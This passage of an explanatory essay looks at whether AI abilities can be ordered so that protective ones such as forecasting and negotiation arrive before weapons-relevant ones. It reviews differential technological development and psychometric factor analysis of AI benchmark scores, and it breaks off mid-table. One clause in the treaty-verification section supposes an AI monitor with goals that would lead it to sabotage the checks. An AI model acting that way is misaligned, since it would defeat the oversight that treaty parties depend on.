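# General capability factors in AI and the limits of choosing which abilities arrive first

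## Why the order in which AI abilities arrive could matter

An AI model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. Stronger models tend to score higher in mathematics, programming and science at the same time, so a single number can summarize many test results with fairly little loss of information. The *general capability factor* is the statistical dimension behind that number. *Co-movement* is the tendency of abilities in different domains to rise together as models improve.

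An AI system that forecasts wars or epidemics well could help people avoid them, while one that gives expert help with a biological weapon could get many people killed. Several researchers have therefore proposed *sequencing*, which means deliberately influencing which AI abilities become usable first, so that the protective ones have a head start. Whether anyone can do this depends a good deal on how closely improvements in different abilities are linked.

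### Models, benchmarks and correlations

A *model* here is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce outputs such as text, code or predictions. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. For example, in the MirrorCode benchmark from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, a model works alone for up to weeks at a time to rebuild real computer programs from scratch. The best score by July 2026 was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

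A test score is sometimes only weak evidence of an ability. A model may do very well on programming tests and still save working programmers little time. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) regard the link between benchmark results and real productivity as unclear. The level of ability that matters in the end is the *threshold* at which a system becomes useful or dangerous for a stated purpose, and a score alone does not show where that threshold lies.

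*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. It runs from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect opposition). Take five invented models, from oldest to newest, with scores out of 100 on two tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Rank | Programming | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 35 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 50 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 65 | 2 | 30 | 2 |
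| E | 80 | 1 | 45 | 1 |

The two rankings agree except that B and C swap places. Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure, uses the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks, which is 2 here. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.9. Someone who knew only the mathematics results could guess the programming ranking almost perfectly, but would need more information to guess the programming scores, which are far lower.

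### Differential technological development

The idea of putting protective technologies first is much older than AI. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg identifies the Mohists of China's Warring States era as forerunners. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and spread knowledge of siege defence to make conquest impractical.

The modern term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) starts from the weakness of bans. In a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, someone will evade a ban on a commercially attractive technology, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal to humanity if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Bostrom thought people can still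 influence the speed at which technologies develop and "potentially the sequence" in which they appear. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them first.

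In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen goes through this passage line by line. He thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since people sensibly fit door locks even though a lock will not stop a determined burglar. His more difficult objection is that technologies are hard to sort into defensive and offensive. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country behind one has less to fear from retaliation and may be readier to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting early shows the same difficulty. It included superintelligence, because it would help with nanotechnology and other threats, but Nielsen suspects that few people today would class work on superintelligence as protective.

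Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to turn the idea into something that a government or research funder could use. Their precedent was climate policy, where states have pushed low-emission technologies ahead of others to limit a known harm. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish technologies by their effect on risk:

- Risk-increasing technologies cause slow, insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe.
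- Safety technologies modify a risky technology so that it does less harm, as carbon capture does for a fossil-fuel power plant.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is.
- Substitute technologies deliver a similar benefit with less risk, as solar power does.

The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. They first presented the idea as a principle of responsible innovation. In their December 2023 revision, they present it more modestly, as one way to generate policy options that then need wider scrutiny.

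Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless research effectively stops, but this leaves the order open. As Sandberg points out, long sea voyages didn't have to come before vaccines, and if vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought. People are now trying to influence the order of technologies by installing encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone has one powerful enough to break the older kind.

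Sandberg's conditions for successful sequencing are less encouraging for AI. Sequencing works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem and its effects are easy to judge. It works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose uses are hard to predict and can be good or bad.

### From technologies to abilities

Vaccines and ocean-going ships came from different people using different tools, so either could easily have come first. Large language models are extremely general-purpose, and the same model may be able to forecast an epidemic and explain how to cultivate a pathogen. Choosing which AI abilities arrive first therefore means ordering abilities that share hardware, training methods and often a single program.

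Chan and colleagues consider what would happen if AI took over much of AI research and progress sped up. AI forecasting could help defenders against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks by predicting when and how attackers might act. If forecasting is easier to automate than help with such weapons, faster progress would bring a net benefit, because defenders would have better forecasts than before at any given level of weapons help. If weapons help is easier to automate, defenders would have worse forecasts at that level. Chan and colleagues add that many abilities are useful to both attackers and defenders. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them, so the order that matters is whether defenders use the ability before attackers get it.

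Forecasting, negotiation and treaty verification are the main *coordination abilities*, which help people foresee problems and reach or verify agreements. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes what each might contribute. Forecasts that rival parties both trust could align their expectations. Negotiation tools could find agreements that human negotiators miss when time is short, the parties are many or the relevant facts are secret. A trustworthy AI inspector could check compliance without leaking what it saw, which would help when all parties would sign a treaty if they believed the others would keep it. Forethought wants developers to speed up such tools because, when progress is rapid, even a small head start could let a remedy arrive before the risk it addresses rather than after. In *International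 AI projects should promote differential AI development*, Forethought goes further and hopes for systems that are superhuman only in helpful domains, as chess programs are only in chess, before more general or dangerous ones exist.

The other group is *weapons-relevant abilities*, which could help someone build or use biological, chemical, cyber or other weapons. The division between the two groups is imperfect. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a few people take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could be used for extortion. Timing also matters for verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that many ways of checking a treaty on AI rely on hardware that takes a long time to replace. If AI advances quickly, it may defeat those checks before anyone can renew them. AI could also strengthen them,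 provided that the AI system monitoring the treaty has no goals that would give it a reason to sabotage the checks. "Helpful" and "dangerous" are shorthand for what an ability would mostly do, and Nielsen's doubts about such labels apply to them too.

### The argument against sequencing

Suppose the labels are right and everyone agrees on which abilities should come first. There is still a short argument that nobody can bring this about:

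1. Models' scores across different domains correlate strongly.
2. The correlation reflects one underlying ability.
3. Developers can mainly raise that ability, and can do little to raise one skill alone.
4. So helpful and dangerous abilities cross their thresholds together, or in an order that nobody can choose.

The first premise is empirical. Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one general capability score. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that when the index drew on 39 benchmarks, this score predicted models' results on the individual tests well. But a strong correlation between mathematics and programming does not settle whether bargaining skill or knowledge of pathogens improves with them, so the most direct evidence on sequencing would come from testing many models on the specific abilities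 in question. A well-made test on which the usual ranking of models did not hold would count against the premise, as would signs that the choice of benchmarks had produced the pattern.

Premise 2 is a claim about what causes the pattern, and more correlations of the same kind cannot establish it. Epoch AI explains why by contrasting two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a model that improves in that ability gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each take their own work to improve, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would be roughly the same in both worlds.

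Testing models on an unusual task might help distinguish the deep world from the contingent one. If developers had never prepared their models for the task, we would still expect scores in line with general capability in the deep world, whereas in the contingent world they could easily fall behind. But outsiders do not know what developers trained the models on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Developers' spending is another clue. Heavy purchases of specialised training material suggest that each skill needs separate work, though the same material might improve many skills at once.

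The third premise is about what developers can do, and it and the second premise need not both be true. It is true almost by definition in the deep world and false in the contingent world. Even in the contingent world, it might look true for years, because a company that sells a general assistant has little reason to improve one skill and neglect the rest. The best evidence comes from experiments that train or prompt a model for one skill and then measure what happens to the others.

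The essay *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* is pessimistic about improving the skills that AI safety research needs without improving AI research in general. It notes that training on logic problems has raised scores on unrelated mathematics benchmarks, and that the instruction to "think step by step" helped models across many kinds of problem. Perhaps a model cannot become good at philosophy without becoming good at messy conceptual thinking of every sort. The author would reconsider if someone accelerated a narrow ability in a language model by a method with no wider use. Sequencing does not require a method that narrow, since one that raised forecasting a great deal and weapons-relevant ability a little would still change their relative timing. Some skills may also be less tied to general AI progress than philosophy is. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools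 for Existential Security* (2025) treat automated negotiation as peripheral to AI progress as a whole.

Step 4 also depends on where the thresholds lie, which the first three premises do not address. Assessing it requires knowing how much general capability a system needs before each ability becomes useful or dangerous in practice, and whether anything besides the model changes that threshold. For example, even an accurate forecasting system is of little use to officials who do not trust it, and a model's knowledge of pathogens matters less to an attacker who cannot get access to the model.

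### Arriving together and arriving in a fixed order

People easily confuse the two conclusions joined by "or" in step 4. The first is that helpful and dangerous abilities arrive at the same time, and the second is that nobody can change the order in which they arrive.

Two abilities can improve almost together and still become usable years apart. In the five invented models, mathematics and programming scores have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose that the threshold for usability is a score of 50 on both tests. Model C reaches it in mathematics, but model E, two models later, has still not reached it in programming.

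A fixed order can be good or bad. If forecasting becomes useful at a lower level of general capability than weapons help becomes dangerous, then useful forecasting comes first without anyone arranging it. Chan and colleagues describe this favourable case. If the levels are reversed, dangerous weapons help comes first, and changing research priorities will not help because the order is fixed.

Two abilities that would arrive together by default might also be the easiest to reorder, since a slight push on either would put it ahead. If so, evidence that abilities arrive together is not evidence against sequencing, and Forethought's hope for small head starts depends on cases of roughly this kind. Past scores can help show how far apart two abilities have tended to arrive, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the order could have been different, unless someone at the time was trying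 to advance one ability without the other.

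## How one general factor is extracted from benchmark scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. This pattern, in which all tests in a set correlate positively with one another, is called the *positive manifold*. Spearman explained it by a single unobserved quantity that he called *g*, for general intelligence.

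Researchers can apply the same method to AI by treating benchmarks as the tests and models as the people who take them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025. Eight of the benchmarks had enough models in common to compare. All 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. Human mental tests correlate less strongly, with an average of 0.45 to 0.50 according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

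### The one-factor model

The simplest account of a positive manifold is that every score has the same ingredients:

score = loading × general factor + specific skill + noise

Each model has a single value for the general factor, and each test has a *loading*, a number that measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. A model's *specific skill* is the part of its ability in a domain that the general factor does not predict. Noise covers accidents such as lucky guesses and wrongly marked questions. Researchers usually standardize the scores first by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every test has a variance of 1.

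If specific skills and noise are unrelated from test to test, two tests can correlate only through the general factor. Their correlation is then the product of their loadings, which measure how much each test depends on that factor. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. The loadings can also be estimated from the correlations, without observing the factor itself. Suppose three invented tests correlate at 0.72 for mathematics and programming, 0.63 for mathematics and negotiation, and 0.56 for programming and negotiation. The squared loading of mathematics is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for programming and 0.7 for negotiation.

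Three loadings can usually fit three positive correlations exactly, so the model was unlikely to fail in this small example. With ten tests, ten loadings have to reproduce 45 correlations, and the model can fail badly.

The squared loading is the share of a test's variance that comes from the general factor. In the example, it is 81% for mathematics but only 49% for negotiation, where specific skill and noise account for the other 51%. How much of that is specific skill matters a lot for sequencing, because a developer might be able to build up a specific skill, whereas noise is just measurement error. Separating the two requires testing the same skill more than once, ideally with different questions.

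### Principal component analysis and factor analysis

*Principal component analysis* compresses a table of scores into fewer numbers. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that varies most among the models when the squared weights must add up to 1. The second is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. Each component's variance is its *eigenvalue*. If each of the p tests is scaled to have a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to p, so the first component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by p.

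Suppose that every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, r. No test stands out, so each gets the same weight, 1/√p. The weighted sum then has a variance of 1 + (p − 1)r, and the first component's share is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. If every pair correlated at exactly 0.73, the first principal component would explain 12.68/17, or about 75%, of the variance in standardized scores, and each of the other 16 components would explain about 1.6%.

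The formula can also be written as r + (1 − r)/p, so the share depends mostly on the average correlation. Someone who knows that 17 tests correlate at 0.73 learns almost nothing new from being told that one component explains 75% of the variance. The share is also higher when there are fewer tests. At the same correlation, it would be 78% for five tests and 87% for two. Krakauer's first component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88.

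*Factor analysis* separates the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to one of them, which principal component analysis does not do. The analyst chooses loadings so that the product of any two tests' loadings is as close as possible to their observed correlation, and attributes the rest of each test's variance to specific skill and noise. In the example with 17 tests, every loading would be the square root of 0.73, about 0.85, and the general factor would account for 73% of the variance instead of 75%. The two-point difference is specific skill and noise that the weighted sum had included. The difference can be much larger if one test behaves oddly, which is one reason Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer factor analysis in *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

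### Deciding how many factors to keep

Any table of scores yields several components, so analysts need a rule for how many to keep. *Kaiser's rule* keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means that the component accounts for more variance than a single test does. This rule tends to keep too many, because chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 even in random data, especially when there are few models relative to the number of tests.

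*Parallel analysis* tests whether a component is larger than chance would produce. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all, usually 95%, of the corresponding random ones. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, each being one model at one setting of reasoning effort. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, against a cut-off of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, against a cut-off of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula gives for 12 tests with Zhu's average correlation of 0.79.

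### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

These methods work best on a complete table, and tables of AI scores are mostly gaps. There is little point in running a 2019 model on the hardest mathematics tests of 2025, where it would score zero, or in running a new model on a test that all new models pass. The ECI gets round this by giving each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale as the models' capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the equation behind it:

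score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on the benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit below the difficulty should score 12%, and a model half a unit above it should score 88%. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, so the top score on such a benchmark would rise from 12% to 88% in under two years.

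The equation is closely related to the one-factor model. Inverting the S-curve gives a straight line in C with slope α, so α is roughly equivalent to a factor loading.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with three scores or fewer. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This places two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

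The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so only differences between models are meaningful. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the WinoGrande benchmark at difficulty 0 and slope 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

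Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that one number fully describes a model, though they do not believe it does, and then checked how well the predictions held up. Capability, difficulty and slope explained an average of 71% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures are optimistic because the same scores were used in the fit. A comparison with METR's *time horizon* estimates is more persuasive because they come from outside the index. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Estimated capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for a single benchmark.

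Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Errors that recur across a developer's models look more like differences in specific skills than noise.

A single index hides such differences, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very good in its own field. Epoch AI now also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all scaled to match the general one. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The 5-point gap roughly measures the model's specific skill in mathematics.

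### One factor, three or eight

In an early study of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models, most of them from the period of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The three factors explained 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The sample was tiny for factor analysis and the fit was poor, but a second analysis with Bayesian methods, which cope better with small samples, gave much the same factors. The factors correlated with each other at between 0.22 and 0.51, which is some sign of a more general ability.

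Ilić and Gignac had far more data, with scores from 591 downloadable models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. By analogy with human intelligence, they expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it, but they found only one narrower ability, which combined knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Parallel analysis had suggested a single factor, but a statistical model with only that factor fitted the correlations badly. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

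The paper also discusses why the correlations were so much higher than in people. One reason is that the tests were long and therefore reliable. Among the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, still well above the human figure. Another possible reason is that the tests were rather alike, and none measured spatial ability.

Epoch AI's correlations compare how benchmarks rank the models. It included only benchmarks that shared at least five models with each of the others, and sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Its summary gives a median correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. Its longer description of the analysis reverses these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks instead of 17. The summary's order is more plausible, because tests of similar things ought to agree more. Either way the gap is modest, and a model's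 coding scores predict its mathematics ranking nearly as well as another mathematics test would. The ECI itself had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, and the lowest was 0.46. These correlations are partly circular, since the ECI is calculated from the benchmarks.

Epoch AI also ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores with estimates based on the five most similar cases. The first component explained about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

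The second component was small, and its statistical significance was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness". The five lowest all came from OpenAI. The two components are uncorrelated by construction, so Claudiness describes how models' profiles differ apart from overall capability. A borderline result is weak evidence, but this one matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

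Two later studies appear to disagree about the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models on 44 tasks and recovered eight skills, among them long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Tasks with the same format sometimes fell under different skills. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA fell under graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA under long-document comprehension.

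*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures, using individual answers from more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The structure that best predicted withheld answers, by a small margin, combined a general factor with a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. Its average error was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for six unconnected factors.

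| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for choosing | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of competing structures | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule | 1 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
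| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Prediction of withheld answers | 1 general, 6 specific |

### Why the number of factors varies

A factor can appear only if some of the tests depend on it. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor because four of their tasks measured next-word prediction directly. Models trained to follow instructions tended to do worse on those tasks and better at reasoning, so scores on the two abilities diverged. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks measures raw next-word prediction, so this factor could not appear there. Including near-duplicate tests strengthens whatever factor they share. For example, three of the tests that Ilić and Gignac used were mixtures of knowledge questions, and they correlated with one another at 0.98 or more.

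Scores on an unusual test can be nearly unrelated to scores on standard benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the test-taker works out the missing piece in a grid of patterns. Scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a reliable estimate, but a high average correlation among popular benchmarks does not rule out such a result.

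The correlations between tests also depend on which models are included. Suppose that tests correlate at 0.73 across a wide range of models, with the general factor accounting for 0.73 of each test's variance and everything else for 0.27. If we keep only models of similar strength, and this halves the standard deviation of general capability, the factor's contribution to the variance falls from 0.73 to a quarter of that, 0.1825, while the rest stays at 0.27. The correlation drops to 0.1825 / (0.1825 + 0.27), or about 0.40, even though the tests and the remaining models are the same.

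In Epoch AI's data, the models with METR time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other tests. A difference in range may partly account for why Epoch AI's first component explained only half of the variance, when the median correlation would suggest about 75%. The component analysis left out benchmarks older than 2023 and also relied on estimated scores.

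The rule for when to stop extracting components can also create factors. In the example of the 17 tests that all correlate at 0.73, a single factor produces every correlation. The first component explains 75% of the variance and each of the others explains 1.6%, so an analyst who insisted on explaining 85% would need eight components. Maimon and colleagues also applied Kaiser's rule, which would have rejected the last seven components here. But that rule is lenient for a table of 60 models and 44 tests, where random numbers alone would produce a largest eigenvalue of around 3. Maimon and colleagues report that the skills they found stayed much the same when they varied the tasks and models, and they do not claim that eight is the one correct number.

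Two analysts who agree on the number of factors can still disagree about what the factors are. The correlations determine the space that the factors span but not the direction of the axes within it, so analysts rotate the axes until the factors are easy to interpret. Maimon and colleagues treat their skills as uncorrelated. Zhu allows factors to correlate, because requiring them to be uncorrelated spreads the shared variance over axes that look more independent than they are. When Zhu extracted three factors as an experiment, two of the three pairs correlated at about 0.7. A general factor can therefore be present in data that someone else has described as eight separate skills, and neither description shows whether a developer could raise one skill without raising the others.

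### Objections to treating the factor as a capability

*Construct validity* is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A reader can accept all the correlations above and still doubt that the factor behind them is a capability.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Spearman's method uses only the scores. That is reasonable for people, but models have a countable number of *parameters*, the values they learn in training, and models with more parameters do better on many tests. According to Zhu, the average correlation in Kearns's data fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after controlling for model size. Even after this large drop, the positive manifold is about as strong as the one in people.

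Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no drop. Size and date may be causes of general capability, or signs of its causes, rather than alternative explanations for the scores. But a number that mostly reflects size and date is still not much help in choosing between two models of the same size and age.

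Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, a regularity in the scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that would explain the regularity. Every method in this section estimates psychometric *g*. The regularity is not perfectly stable, since the first component explained a smaller share of the variance among the newest models in Krakauer's data.

Many entries on public leaderboards are lightly modified copies or mixtures of a few original models, so treating them as independent models makes the results look more precise than they are. Hardy and colleagues found that who contributed an entry accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Developers also train with popular benchmarks in mind, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more aggressively. Training for all the well-known tests at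 once would raise those scores together, as in Epoch AI's contingent world.

Predicting scores that were not used to estimate the factor is a fairer test. Zhu withheld one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. Four of the benchmarks were meant to resemble paid professional work or complex use of software tools. For these, a plain average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using several factors also predicted most of the other benchmarks better than the average did, even though parallel analysis had kept only one factor. The advantage was small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. When Zhu predicted one professional benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors, so the result does not show that academic tests alone can predict professional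 skill.

Zhu recommends a similar procedure for any new benchmark. Its makers should remove the effect of release date and check whether the new test separates from the general factor. They should then withhold its scores and check whether several factors predict them better than one average does. This prediction step works only if the existing collection contains related tests. For abilities the collection does not yet cover, which may well include bargaining, Zhu advises comparing the scores with a measure of performance outside the benchmarks.

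## Why scores in different domains rise together

Quite different processes could produce the same general factor, because it only summarizes scores. The argument against sequencing depends on a distinction between a "deep" world and a "contingent" one, which comes from Greg Burnham, the head of benchmarks at Epoch AI. In a mostly deep world, a developer who wants better forecasting has to accept improvements in everything else too. Skills would also rise together in a mostly contingent world, but because companies choose to pay for all of them, and they could choose otherwise.

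### The deep and contingent worlds

Scores in physics and programming could rise together because one ability underlies both. In this "deep" world, training on physics problems also improves programming if it raises that ability. The scores could instead rise together because developers work on each skill separately. In this "contingent" world, training on physics problems does not improve programming.

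Epoch AI points out that AI has looked like each of these worlds at different times. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text, yet they beat specialized programs at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds because developers differ in how much they can spend. Suppose three developers in the contingent world have budgets of $10 million, $20 million and $40 million, and each spends half on mathematics and half on programming. The richest will have the best model in both subjects and the poorest will have the worst. Scores will correlate strongly even though training on mathematics did not improve any model's programming. The correlation would weaken only if developers divided their budgets very differently.

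The two worlds differ more in whether a skill that everyone neglects still improves. It does in the deep world, but in the contingent world someone has to pay for every gain, so broad progress lasts only as long as the funding. Intermediate cases are possible and probably more realistic, since work on one skill may help some others a lot and the rest hardly at all.

### Shared training data and computing power

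Developers usually begin with *pretraining*, a long stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. According to Kearns, this would raise many scores at once because text from the internet records many kinds of human thinking, such as political argument, mathematical reasoning and the recall of historical facts. A model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at imitating each of them. *Neural scaling laws* describe how prediction improves smoothly when developers increase the model's size, data and computing power in the right proportions. The computing power used in training has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. Before that, the same growth took about five years.

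Kearns built this explanation into a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and these determine its scores, with some measurement error. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the statistical model accounted for the scores without the dominant factor that ordinary factor analysis finds. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws alone. Several distinct capabilities may well underlie the general factor, but making a language model bigger still raises all of them.

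A shared cause can also work through many separate abilities. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in 1916, and Krakauer lists it among the main challenges to *g*. If there were 100 unrelated small skills and each test drew on a random 80 of them, two tests would share 64 skills on average. If each skill also varied equally among models and counted equally, the tests would correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8, which is close to the correlations between real AI benchmarks. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor even though no general ability existed.

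Choosing which abilities arrive first could still be hard under Thomson's account. A developer who improved ten of the 100 skills would raise scores on nearly every test a little. To raise one ability alone, the developer would have to find skills that this ability depends on and most others do not.

### Release date

Later models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods than earlier ones. Comparing models from different years can therefore produce a strong correlation between skills that are almost unrelated among models of the same age. Here are eight invented models:

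| Model | Year | Mathematics | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 24 | 24 |
| B | 2023 | 28 | 36 |
| C | 2023 | 32 | 32 |
| D | 2023 | 36 | 28 |
| E | 2025 | 54 | 62 |
| F | 2025 | 58 | 58 |
| G | 2025 | 62 | 54 |
| H | 2025 | 66 | 66 |

The Pearson correlation between mathematics and negotiation scores is 0.2 among the 2023 models and 0.2 among the 2025 models, but 0.93 across all eight. The combined correlation is so much higher because the average score on both tests rose from 30 to 60 between the two years. This rise contributes 1,800 to the sum of squared deviations for each test, and 1,800 to the sum of products that measures how the tests vary together. Differences between models from the same year add only 160 to each sum of squares and 32 to the sum of products. The correlation across all eight models is therefore (1,800 + 32) / (1,800 + 160).

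The 0.93 figure is of little use for choosing between two 2025 models for a negotiation. It is more useful for guessing whether models from 2027 will negotiate better than those from 2025, provided that whatever raised both averages continues.

Krakauer measured how much of the general factor in real scores comes from this effect. The main analysis used the 19 models, out of 39, that had scores on all five core benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Release date alone accounted for 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores.

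To remove the effect of date, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but the component still easily passed a parallel analysis. Models that were unusually good at mathematics for their date tended to be good at science and programming for their date too.

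The shared rise over time therefore exaggerates the factor but does not create it. The factor could still arise in the contingent world, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and in their developers' budgets. In the deep world, newer models score higher because they have more of the single ability, so subtracting the time trend can also remove real improvement.

### Whether the factor is weakening

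Krakauer also analysed models from different periods separately and found that the general factor seemed to strengthen and then weaken. These are the first component's shares of the variance, with the number of models in brackets. The four-benchmark version leaves out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Five benchmarks | Four benchmarks |
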